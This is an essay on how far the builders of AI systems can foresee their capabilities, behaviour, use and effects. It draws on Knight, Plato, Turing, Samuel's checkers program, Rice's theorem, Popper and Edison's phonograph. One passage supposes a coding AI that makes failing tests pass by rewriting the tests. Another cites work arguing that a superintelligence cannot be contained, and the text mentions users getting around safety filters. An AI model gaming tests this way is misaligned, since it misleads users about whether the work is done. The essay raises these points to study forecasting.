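# What the Builders of AI Systems Can and Cannot Foresee About Them

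## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The question is whether building an artificial intelligence (AI) system puts someone in a position to say what good and harm it will do. "Builder" (or "developer") means the people and the organisation that design, train and release a system. Companies that build AI systems often make claims about their products' future. They tell customers what a new system will be good for, and they tell governments which dangers they think they have dealt with. Legislators and journalists ask them what is coming, assuming that whoever built a system knows it best. The question covers companies' promises as well as their reassurances, since claims about benefits are also forecasts.

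### How builders make a language model

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build them in stages. Developers first collect and clean immense amounts of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called "weights". The network guesses the next piece of text, and when it is wrong the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make later guesses slightly better. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the result is a base model with a broad store of information. In post-training, developers shape the base model's behaviour by giving it examples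 to imitate and rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass an automatic check. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they add features such as a chat window, web access and filters, and release the product, sometimes only to their own staff. They continue to update it after release.

Nobody ever writes down what the model will say. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, explains this in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* by comparing language models with a food delivery app. The app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose those words, or why it made a mistake in one place after getting the rest right. Amodei borrows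 his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Builders choose the network's design, the broad type of data and the training method, but the detailed mechanism develops during training.

### Four things a builder might foresee

People who ask what a system "will do" may be asking about its capability, its behaviour, its use or its effect. To see how much these differ, suppose a company builds a homework tutor, a chatbot meant to explain algebra to fourteen-year-olds without giving them the answers.

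Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. The company can give the tutor a thousand algebra problems and count the correct solutions, but it will learn less about the tutor's ability at tasks it didn't think to test. For example, the same model can probably write a passable essay on *Macbeth*, though the algebra team may not have checked.

Behaviour is what the system does, and how often, in the situations it meets. The tutor is able to withhold an answer, but it may not always do so at eleven at night, when a pupil has written for the sixth time that the teacher said it was fine. Its behaviour should therefore be stated as a rate. That rate also depends on which situations arise, and the company's testers may type nothing like what a tired fourteen-year-old would.

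Use is what people do with the system. One pupil checks her working against the AI tutor's, while another pastes in the whole worksheet. A teacher sets harder homework because everybody now has help, and a father who left school early uses the tutor himself after his son has gone to bed.

Effects are the changes that the use causes for people and institutions, such as whether pupils know more algebra by the summer and whether teachers can still learn anything from homework marks. Bengio and colleagues count education among the fields where general-purpose AI is already useful. They also report that widespread student use is undermining existing ways of assessing students, and that early evidence links reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking. Effects are the hardest of the four to establish because the company has to show that the use caused the change. Marks may rise in a year when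 the exam was easy, so the company needs to know how similar pupils did without the tutor.

A builder can be right about one of these and wrong about the next. A tutor that solves nearly every problem could leave a class worse at algebra if the pupils stop practising, and a less accurate one might even help if its mistakes taught them to check answers. To predict the effect from the capability, the company needs to know how pupils use the tutor at home and how teachers use it at school, which it can't learn from the model.

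In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) described a version of this problem for ordinary goods. Because production takes time, a producer has to estimate both what his operations will produce and what people will want when the goods are ready. An AI system's capability and behaviour belong to the first estimate, and its use belongs to the second. Its effects go beyond both estimates because they reach people who never bought the product.

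### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Knight's book is better known for separating risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a person knows how the outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under uncertainty, she doesn't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. If the tutor got 3 per cent of several thousand typical problems wrong, the company faces a risk, because it knows the error rate but not which pupil will get the next wrong answer. Whether three years with the tutor will leave pupils less able to work alone is an uncertainty. The company can name both possible outcomes, but it has no earlier generation of pupils from which to estimate the odds.

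People blur risk and uncertainty because they put numbers on both. Knight noticed that someone judging a single case expresses his opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, and then feels about it as he would about any other odds. So a "3 per cent" from counting errors looks the same on a slide as a "3 per cent" from an engineer's hunch about long-run harm.

Under risk and uncertainty alike, the outcome is at least on somebody's list. Knight set aside a further class of events, so revolutionary and unexpected that he hardly wanted to call the failure to foresee them an error of judgement. Later writers call this condition unawareness. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, defines it as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information, and gives it a formal shape. Let K(E) stand for "she knows that E", ¬ for "not" and ∩ for "and". Then she is unaware of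 E when

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E),

that is, when she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. A builder who wonders whether the tutor will weaken pupils' independence meets only half of this condition, because she knows that she lacks the answer.

Suppose instead that some pupils begin to tell the tutor about violence at home, and that nobody at the company had thought of this. The company had no view about whether pupils would confide in a machine, not even that it was unlikely, because in Schipper's model a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its absence. The model also implies that no one can know she is unaware of a particular event. Even a candid builder therefore cannot list the things she has not thought of.

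Builders can plan to some extent for possibilities they are unaware of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can predict that they will become aware of more possibilities without being able to predict which ones. Someone about to release a radical new technology, for example, can reasonably expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not bring it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection, even if she could conceive of it. This definition covers the early industrialists, who lacked the science to consider a global greenhouse effect, as well as people who are simply absent-minded. A builder may therefore be unaware of a problem that no effort would have revealed, or of one that a phone call to a teacher would have revealed. The law addresses this difference through the concept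 of foreseeability, which depends on whether a reasonable and informed person could have expected the result.

People can also be unaware of the benefits of their choices. Steele and Stefánsson observe that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers were unaware of climate change and so missed one of the best reasons for building it.

### Unintended and unanticipated results

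An unanticipated consequence is a result, welcome or not, that the person acting did not expect. An unintended consequence is a result she did not aim at, though she may have expected it. A person cannot aim at a result she has not thought of, so any result she did not think of is unintended. But she can think of a result without intending it. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug does not aim at the nausea listed on the leaflet, but she knows about it and weighs it against the cure.

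Writers on society often treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. Even the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1936 had traced unanticipated consequences to causes such as ignorance and error, later used the words interchangeably. This confusion can help people excuse harm they foresaw. Suppose the tutor's builders knew that a fair number of pupils would copy answers and didn't want this to happen, but released the tutor anyway because they expected the gains to outweigh it. If they later call the copying an "unintended consequence", they are telling the truth, but most listeners will think nobody foresaw it.

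If the builders really did not expect the copying, the remedy is better forecasting or monitoring. If they expected it and went ahead, their foresight was fine, and the next step is to examine the tradeoff they made and who gave them the right to make it.

### What counts as a successful forecast

People can easily look prescient after an event, so a claim to foresight needs a standard. The forecaster has to state the forecast before the event, and other people have to be able to check it, which means that some result, by some date, would count as a miss. "The tutor will transform learning" can't count as a successful forecast because it doesn't specify a result or a date that would show it was wrong.

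Her probabilities also have to match how often the events happen, a property called calibration. Of twenty forecasts she makes at 90 per cent, about eighteen should come true. If only twelve do, the events she called 90 per cent likely happened 60 per cent of the time. Knight held that the confidence people feel in their judgements is largely independent of the judgements' true value, which is a good reason to judge a forecaster by her record rather than by how confident she sounds. He also allowed that one person's decisions, taken together, show some regularity, though within narrow limits, so a single correct forecast is very weak evidence that a forecaster is reliable.

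Last, the forecast has to beat the guess that nothing will change. Say that 60 per cent of pupils in some group of schools passed algebra last year, the company predicts 70 per cent once they have the tutor, and the figure comes out at 62. The company got the direction right and missed by eight points. Somebody who had never heard of the tutor, and who guessed "same as last year", missed by two. (Where a measure has been climbing steadily for years, the fair version of this guess is that it keeps climbing at the same pace.)

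Calibration alone will not do, because a forecaster can be calibrated and say nothing useful. A common score for probabilities is the average squared gap between each forecast p and its outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)².

A lower score is better. Suppose that 26 of 100 schools drop the tutor within a year. A forecaster who gave every school a 26 per cent chance of dropping it is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.19. A colleague gave twenty schools a 90 per cent chance, and eighteen of them dropped it. She gave the other eighty a 10 per cent chance, and eight of them dropped it. She is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, because she better distinguished the schools that would drop the tutor from those that would keep it.

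A good outcome doesn't prove foresight either. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who releases a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and never whether it might become a pest itself. Their example is based on a real episode in Australia in the 1920s, in which the moth did destroy the cactus. A decision-maker who reasoned like their conservationist would have had a good result despite forecasting badly.

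### The central argument

The case for not taking builders at their word runs as follows.

1. Builders understand their systems incompletely. Training, and no programmer, settles the details of what a model does. Bengio and colleagues add that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.
2. Effects depend on users and institutions that builders do not control. The tutor's makers do not set the homework or mark the exams.
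3. Makers of earlier technologies often failed to foresee the effects of their work.
4. Some harms are hard to undo. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

Therefore builders' assurances are not enough, and society needs precaution before release and monitoring after it.

Incomplete understanding, uncontrolled users and a poor historical record all affect how far to trust an assurance. Irreversibility affects whether to delay a release. If every harm were easy to repair, a company could release its product and fix problems as they appeared, so ignorance would be a reason for monitoring but hardly for delay. Saying that builders do not know enough means only that their word should not settle the matter, since they may still know more about their systems than anyone else does. Precaution can also go wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence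 dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof leave people exposed.

Each premise is open to serious doubt. Builders with an incomplete understanding of a system may still be able to predict its behavior, since prediction does not always require knowing the mechanism. Amodei himself, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, stressed how remarkable it was that more computation and more data make AI systems better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. Users may also be easier to predict than the premise about them implies. Knight argued that a producer can foresee the wants of a multitude more easily and accurately than an individual can foresee his own, and the large AI companies have many users to study. The historical record may be skewed, because people who collect failures of foresight may remember the surprises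 and leave out the forecasts that came true. Irreversible harms may be few, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict or retrain it once trouble appears.

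## Whether making a thing tells you what it will do

Philosophers have disagreed about whether making a thing tells you what it will do. Plato thought someone other than the inventor should judge an invention. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Thomas Hobbes and Giambattista Vico argued that people understand best what they have made. The dispute returned in a new form when engineers began to write programs that learn. By then, mathematicians had proved that some kinds of prediction are impossible for anyone, including the maker.

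### Plato's inventor and Plato's flute-player

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian god, Theuth, who shows his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that one of them, writing, will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that one person can invent an art and another can judge whether it will help or harm its users. He adds that Theuth, as the father of writing, is so fond of it that he has its effect backwards. He predicts that people who can write things down will stop practising their memory, and that they will read a great deal without instruction and so seem wise without being wise.

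Thamus accuses Theuth of both lacking the skill to judge effects and being partial to his own invention. A builder can make up for the missing skill by hiring people who have it, but if he is too fond of his product, he will bias his forecast however much he knows.

The king's own forecast is open to dispute. *The Myth of Technophobia* (Newport, 2019) calls the passage one of the most "weaponized" examples of reactionary scepticism about technology, since Plato seems to dismiss something enormously useful. Thamus may even have been wrong about memory. The anthropologist Jack Goody, whose work First Things' *Memory and Writing* summarises, found word-for-word memorising only in literate societies. Oral societies have neither the techniques for it nor the need, because without a written text there is no fixed original to match. Thamus could still be right that literate people memorise less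 of what they write down, but he named no measure and no date, so nobody can test his forecast. The critic Neil Postman, in *Technopoly* (1992), faulted him for seeing only the harm writing would do. Theuth made the opposite mistake of seeing only its benefits.

So not being the inventor isn't enough to make Thamus a good judge. Socrates comes close to saying this. When his companion Phaedrus teases him for making up Egyptian stories, Socrates replies that Phaedrus should ask whether the words are true, not who is speaking.

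Plato's *Republic* gives a fuller argument, and here the judge is the user. Socrates starts from the premise that the excellence of any implement lies entirely in its use, which the user knows by experience. A flute-player therefore tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well, and the maker follows his instructions. The maker then has correct beliefs about flutes, but he holds them on the word of the player, who has knowledge. Aristotle later made the same point, saying that a householder judges a house better than its builder does, and a dinner guest judges a meal better than the cook.

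This argument is better than the king's because it rests on experience, but it works only once there are experienced players. Thamus was judging writing before any Egyptian had used it, and people who must judge a new kind of AI system before its release are in the same position.

A user's knowledge is also narrow. The player knows whether the flute plays well, but that doesn't settle whether a city is better off with flutes. Earlier in the *Republic*, Socrates excludes both flute-makers and flute-players from his ideal city without consulting the players. Some makers also learn more than the people they serve. Paul Shorey's notes to his translation quote Samuel Taylor Coleridge as saying that a groom knows more about horses than his master.

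### Knowing a thing by making it

Hobbes thought that knowing something scientifically means knowing its actual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’ Philosophy of Science* explains that he believed we receive our ideas of natural things passively. We can see one billiard ball roll up to another and the other move off, but we never perceive the first causing the second to move, so we can work out only what the causes in nature might be. Hobbes thought a maker can know the actual causes of what he makes because he attends to each step as he performs it. He concluded that only geometry and civil philosophy, the study of the state, were truly sciences, since people draw the figures and set up the commonwealth themselves. Gauthier's *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction* quotes a 1656 passage in which Hobbes says that the maker who proves something does no more than "deduce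 the consequences of his own operation".

Geometry fits this account well. Someone who draws a circle by swinging a taut string around a pin knows without measuring that every point on the curve is equally far from the pin, because she kept the string the same length.

The idea that making a thing tells you what it will do fits a commonwealth much less well than it fits geometry. The United States Constitution originally gave each presidential elector two votes and made the runner-up vice-president. The framers knew every clause, having written it. But once parties began to run candidates in pairs, all of a winning party's electors could vote for the same two men, and in 1800 Thomas Jefferson tied with his own running mate, Aaron Burr. The House of Representatives had to break the tie, and the states ratified an amendment in 1804. Unlike a geometer working with string, the framers were making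 rules for politicians who were trying to win.

Vico argued in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people know a thing to the extent that they make it. Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, follows this idea from Hippocrates to modern biology. He also reports that Vico thought people could never fully understand nature, because God made it and they did not, but could still predict and control natural events. If so, a forecaster does not need a maker's knowledge. Sailors, for example, used tide tables long before anyone had a good theory of tides.

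The historian Perez Zagorin doubted that making a thing guarantees understanding it. Vico had applied his principle to history because human beings made it, and Zagorin objected that history is if anything harder to know than nature because it reaches us through ambiguous language. Esposito replies that Vico never meant the principle as a route to certainty. This is a reasonable defence of Vico, but it gives up most of what a builder would want from the principle.

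Esposito's starting point is a harder case. When scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, they wrote a saying of the physicist Richard Feynman into its DNA: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." Some of the same scientists later stripped a genome down to roughly what a cell needs to live and grow. *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome* (Hutchison et al., 2016) reports that the result had 473 genes, including 149 whose biological function they did not know. They had built the genome from chemicals, and the cell was alive. But they had copied most of the design from an existing organism and found out by trial which parts it could spare, so they had never performed the steps that Hobbes's maker learns from.

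AI builders are somewhere between the geometer and these biologists. Every weight in a sense results from a procedure they carried out, but nobody can deduce the weights the way the geometer deduces equal distances, and the only known way to find them is to run the procedure.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The mathematician Ada Lovelace took up the question in 1843, before there were any computers. She translated an article on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. In them she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

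Lovelace's claim is weaker than the one people often read into it, that a computer can never surprise its programmer. In the same note she expected the Analytical Engine to influence science indirectly, because recasting formulas to suit the machine would help people see them in new ways. Elsewhere in the notes she suggested that the Engine might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. She had not invented the Engine and nobody had experience using it, but she described a use that people took up more than a century later.

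In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) answered the stronger claim that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that when a mind grasps a fact, it immediately sees all the consequences. But a person can know every rule of chess without knowing who will win from a given position.

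Turing also gave an example of a program whose maker could predict its output when a user who saw only inputs and outputs might not be able to. His small program on the Manchester computer used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Turing could predict it, given time, because he had the program.

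Turing then proposed a machine that learns. Instead of programming an adult mind, he suggested building something like a child's and educating it with rewards and punishments. He expected the machine's teacher to be very largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but thought the teacher might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. People who quote him on the ignorance usually leave out the part about prediction. A schoolteacher who knows nothing about her pupils' neurons can still predict fairly accurately, months ahead, who will pass an exam. She bases her predictions on their past work, so they are less accurate when the exam is of a new kind.

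### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had by then begun to build a machine of roughly this sort. He described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), checkers being the American name for draughts. His program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score of the form

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is the weight given to that feature. Samuel listed features that he thought had something to do with winning, but he did not specify their weights, or even whether a feature was good or bad. The program found these by playing against a copy of itself. After a move, it compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. To give the learning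 a direction, Samuel fixed in advance that having more pieces than the opponent was good. After eight or ten hours of play, the program could beat him.

Few builders have understood a learning system as well as Samuel understood his checkers program. He had written every rule, and the whole scoring formula would fit on a sheet of paper. He correctly predicted what he cared about most, that the program could learn to play better than he did. But he could not have predicted which weights it would settle on. Training also did not always help, as he learned by watching the program play. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* recounts that long stretches of self-play sometimes made the program worse, and that Samuel got it improving again by setting the largest weight back to zero.

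In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited the program as evidence that machines can get beyond some of their designers' limitations, and so can be both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does. But he worried that understanding it could take them far longer than the machine needs to act, which would be too late to control it.

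Samuel published a reply a few months later and called it a refutation. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel was right about where his program's moves came from, but a person can "put in" a result without knowing what it is. Anyone who types 48,611 × 7,919 into a calculator has put in the answer, in the sense that it follows from what she typed, but she still has to press the button to learn it. Samuel could have traced any single move by hand, but that would have taken far longer than the game. So Wiener had the better case on foresight. Samuel's reply bears more on responsibility, because the people who chose the features and the target can't shift the blame to the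 machine by claiming it has a will of its own.

### What no procedure can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can take any given program and determine what it will do, so better tools cannot close Wiener's gap for every program.

Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs' functions have it and others' lack it. Returning 0 for some input is an example. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always correctly determine whether its function has the property.

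The proof uses Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input x, whether M eventually stops when run on x. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker D for a property P.

1. Consider a program that runs for ever on every input and returns nothing. Assume that its function lacks P. (If it has P, make the same argument for "lacks P".)
2. Pick a program G whose function has P. There must be one, because P is non-trivial.
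3. Take any program M and input x, and write a new program T. When T receives an input y, it first runs M on x and ignores the result. Then it does whatever G would do with y.
4. If M stops on x, T computes the same function as G, so it has P. If M never stops, T never reaches its second step and returns nothing, so it lacks P.
5. D's verdict on T therefore reveals whether M stops on x. No algorithm can reveal that in every case, so D cannot exist.

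The theorem applies even to someone who has the complete code, so a builder has no advantage here. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction with a program that first runs M on x and then harms people. A perfect detector of harmful programs would solve Turing's problem, so they concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. This is correct for a detector that has to judge every possible program. But a company has to judge only the program it is about to release, and it can withhold any program on which its checker returns "don't know".

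Engineers already verify particular programs by mathematical proof. Klein and colleagues, in *seL4* (2009), proved that the core of an operating system, some 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. They managed it partly because they wrote the code with the proof in mind, which training a neural network does not allow.

For a language model on its own, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A model that reads a limited amount of text and writes a reply of limited length always stops, so with its random choices fixed, someone could in principle try every input. But if it reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs to try, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The builder must test a sample and hope that it resembles what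 users will type. Once a model can keep notes and write and run programs, Turing's halting problem also becomes a practical obstacle, because those programs may never stop.

### Predicting a stronger player

Some predictions get easier as a system gets more capable. A club player who sits down against the world chess champion can predict, with great confidence, that she will lose. The rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess puts a number on this. If one player's rating is d points above another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

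E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Yet the club player can't say which moves will beat her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), explained why these go together. If she could always tell where the champion would move, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. Her ignorance of the moves follows from the gap in skill, and the same gap is what makes the result predictable. (The ignorance is only partial. Anyone can foresee a forced recapture, and the author of a chess program can find its next move by running another copy.)

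We can predict that a chess champion will beat a weaker player without predicting her moves. Builders can forecast some benefits of AI in the same way. A company can reasonably expect a stronger mathematical system to solve more problems, even if the company hasn't solved those problems itself. But this reasoning depends on conditions that most work outside chess doesn't meet. Everybody knows what the champion is trying to do, the rules forbid her to win by stealing a piece, and her rating is based on many past games of the same kind.

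Suppose a user asks an AI system that writes software to make a set of failing tests pass. A more capable system is more likely to get them to pass, but it may do so by repairing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they no longer detect it. The builder can't predict which from a forecast of the system's capability. The difference matters a great deal to the user, so the builder also needs to forecast the system's behaviour, which requires knowing what training actually taught it to pursue.

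### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper made an argument about society that would limit what builders can foresee, however transparent their systems became. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict this growth, so nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. He supported the second premise by arguing that if we could anticipate today what we will learn only tomorrow, we would already know it today. Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction, the forecaster has to describe a wheel, and in doing so he invents it.

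Popper's argument holds for the content of a discovery, but forecasters often don't need to know the content. They can predict that someone will calculate more digits of π without knowing the digits, or extend a trend to predict roughly how fast a technology will improve. People may also have an idea long before anyone builds it, as with Lovelace's musical Engine, and then forecasters only have to predict the money and engineering. Popper himself allowed conditional social predictions, such as what will happen to prices if supply falls.

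What an AI system will do depends partly on what people learn to do with it. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to one of OpenAI's models. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. They had not built the model and did not alter it. OpenAI could have predicted that users would find better ways of asking, but it could not have listed them all in advance without finding them itself. The same is true of the ways users find around a safety filter.

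### What builders know and what users know

The builder still has evidence that outsiders mostly lack, starting with the training data. If a model does well on a medical exam, the builder can check whether the exam questions were in that data, while an outsider may have to guess whether the model memorised the answers. The builder also knows what the training rewarded. If the company behind the algebra tutor rewarded replies that pupils rated highly, it has reason to check for flattery before releasing the tutor. Internal tests show how unreleased versions failed and how the model behaves with its filters off. Researchers inside the company can also examine the model's weights, though how much they can learn from them is a separate question.

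After release, the builder can see from usage logs what thousands or millions of people ask for. No single user has comparable information, and a company can use it to make forecasts about its next model. Logs also help with Plato's difficulty about new inventions, because the maker doesn't have to wait for users to report back, as Plato's flute-maker did.

But the logs record only what happens on the screen. When a pupil closes the tutor after ten minutes, she may have understood the problem or given up. Her teacher can find out by asking her to do a similar one on the board. The teacher also knows that this class has a new syllabus, and that one boy's homework suddenly reads like a textbook. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), called this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". It is scattered among many people, and much of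 it never reaches anyone who could combine it.

There is some evidence that users of this kind know things makers do not. In *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process* (1976), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, examined 111 improvements to scientific instruments such as electron microscopes. In about 80 per cent of the cases that users judged significant, a user had invented, prototyped and tested the improvement before any manufacturer did. This supports the remark about flutes in the *Republic*. But von Hippel's users were scientists who could take an instrument apart, and he counted inventions, which are easier to notice than slow harms. A fourteen-year-old who relies on an AI tutor every evening may be the last to notice if it is harming her algebra.

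The builder's extra evidence improves his forecasts only if he assesses it fairly, and in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Thamus doubts that an inventor can. Other people can use the evidence to improve their own forecasts only if the builder shares it. A company may be right that its logs contain no sign of trouble, but unless it shares them, a teacher or a regulator has to take its word for it.

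## What inventors of earlier technologies failed to foresee

People who distrust the assurances of AI companies often cite inventors who had little idea what their inventions would do. Whether we can learn anything about AI from these stories depends on why those inventors were wrong and how often other inventors were right.

### Merton's five causes

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have results that nobody expected.

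The simplest cause is ignorance. Merton thought some ignorance was sensible, because finding things out takes time and energy that people need for other purposes, and they often have to act before they know enough. He also counted as ignorance cases in which tiny differences in circumstances lead to very different results. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015), a review of how later sociologists used his scheme, lists this complexity as a separate cause.

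People can err in judging their situation, predicting what will follow, choosing an action or carrying it out. Merton thought people often assume that whatever worked before will work again. A company whose last three chatbots caused no trouble may wrongly assume that its fourth won't either.

Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the immediate result so much that she doesn't consider other consequences, even ones she could have found out about. Basic values can have the same effect, since a person who feels bound to do something may not ask what the consequences will be. Merton's example was the Puritans, who worked hard and spent little because their religion required it. This made them rich, and their wealth then weakened their habit of frugality.

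Finally, a prediction can change its own outcome once people hear it. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would sink further into misery. Merton argued that socialists who preached this helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. The millennium bug may be a more recent case, because programmers spent years repairing old code before 2000, though Averill classes it as a false alarm in *Unintended Consequences*.

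More information would remove ignorance and prevent some errors, but it does little for a builder who would rather not consider the consequences. Merton also warned that people may later claim to have intended whatever happened. He compared them to a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was "simply dismounting".

### Why people miss the uses of an invention

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why people so often fail to see what an invention will be good for, even after it works. Much of his answer is that an invention's value depends on other inventions, some of which do not exist yet. The laser, for example, was of no particular use for telephone calls until engineers could send its light through a suitable glass fibre. The optical fibre of the early 1960s was too crude for this, so predicting the laser's effect on telephones would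 have required predicting better fibre too.

Improvements to the invention itself were also hard to foresee. In the late 1940s, people who expected the world to need only a few computers were thinking of machines like ENIAC, which was over 100 feet long and used 18,000 vacuum tubes. Rosenberg says they were not necessarily far wrong about computers of that kind. But they did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

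The complementary changes can take decades. Rosenberg dates the electric age from the dynamos of the early 1880s, but electric factories began to raise measured productivity noticeably only in the 1920s. Owners often had to redesign the whole factory to get the benefit, and those with sound steam-powered buildings were in no hurry. The share of American factories using electric power rose from a quarter in 1910 to three quarters in 1930.

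Inventors also tend to work on one narrow problem. The British engineers who developed the steam engine wanted to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. Other inventors picture a new technology as a supplement to an old one. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected ships and navies to use it to send private messages where nobody could run a wire. David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little schooling, saw that it could bring music and news into every home. Marconi understood the device better than Sarnoff did, but that didn't help him guess what people would want from it.

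However, many of the people who guessed wrong in Rosenberg's examples were not makers. Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. So Rosenberg's evidence suggests that new technologies surprise nearly everybody, and gives no reason to think that makers forecast worse than other people.

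### Edison's list for the phonograph

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph, the first machine that could record sound and play it back, in 1877. The next year, in *The Phonograph and Its Future*, he described how people would use it. He included only uses he considered actual or probable, and admitted that nobody could yet say what the limits were. The phonograph's "main utility", he wrote, would be letter-writing and other dictation. A businessman would record a message on a sheet of foil and post it to his correspondent, who would play it back. Edison also listed recorded books, teaching, music, the last words of dying relatives, talking toys and clocks, advertising, famous speeches and the recording of telephone calls. The Chicago Tribune's *The Future of the Phonograph* treated this as "an official statement" of what was probable, because the inventor had written it.

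The early machines sold badly because their recordings were fragile and hard to understand, according to Stephens (2023) in *From Talking Machines to Music Machines*. After Edison and his rivals improved their machines in the late 1880s, agents put coin-operated ones in hotels, drug stores and beer gardens, where customers paid a nickel to hear music and comic recitations. By the early twentieth century, manufacturers were selling record players for the home and signing opera stars such as Enrico Caruso. Stephens concludes that neither Edison nor Bell, whose laboratory built a competing machine, foresaw how his invention would revolutionise the music business.

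Edison foresaw that people would use the phonograph for music, but he misjudged how important music would be. He wrote that the phonograph would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music", and he hoped to reproduce the soprano Adelina Patti's voice. He also partly misjudged how people would use it for music. One of his examples was a friend who would call in the morning and record a song for the evening's company, but customers came to mostly buy records that other people had made.

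Several of Edison's other forecasts came true. Dictation became a business, and in 1908 the retailer Sears had about 200 stenographers producing some 10,000 letters a day from recordings. Edison also thought that recordings would be invaluable for preserving languages. Researchers made thousands of recordings at the turn of the century, and communities now use some of them to revive endangered languages.

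Edison's predictions were least accurate where they were most specific. He wrote that children could "safely" expect talking dolls by the following Christmas. His company made them briefly in 1890, twelve years late, and they worked badly and sold poorly.

Louis Glass, a California businessman, disagreed with Edison about using the phonograph for entertainment. The radio programme Sound Beat recounts that Glass and a partner built and patented a coin-operated phonograph while Edison openly discouraged the trend. By then Edison had come to loathe selling phonographs for entertainment. He could see that people were paying for music, so what Merton called basic values explains his resistance better than ignorance does. Glass had the advantage that Plato gave the flute-player, because he could watch the machine in use.

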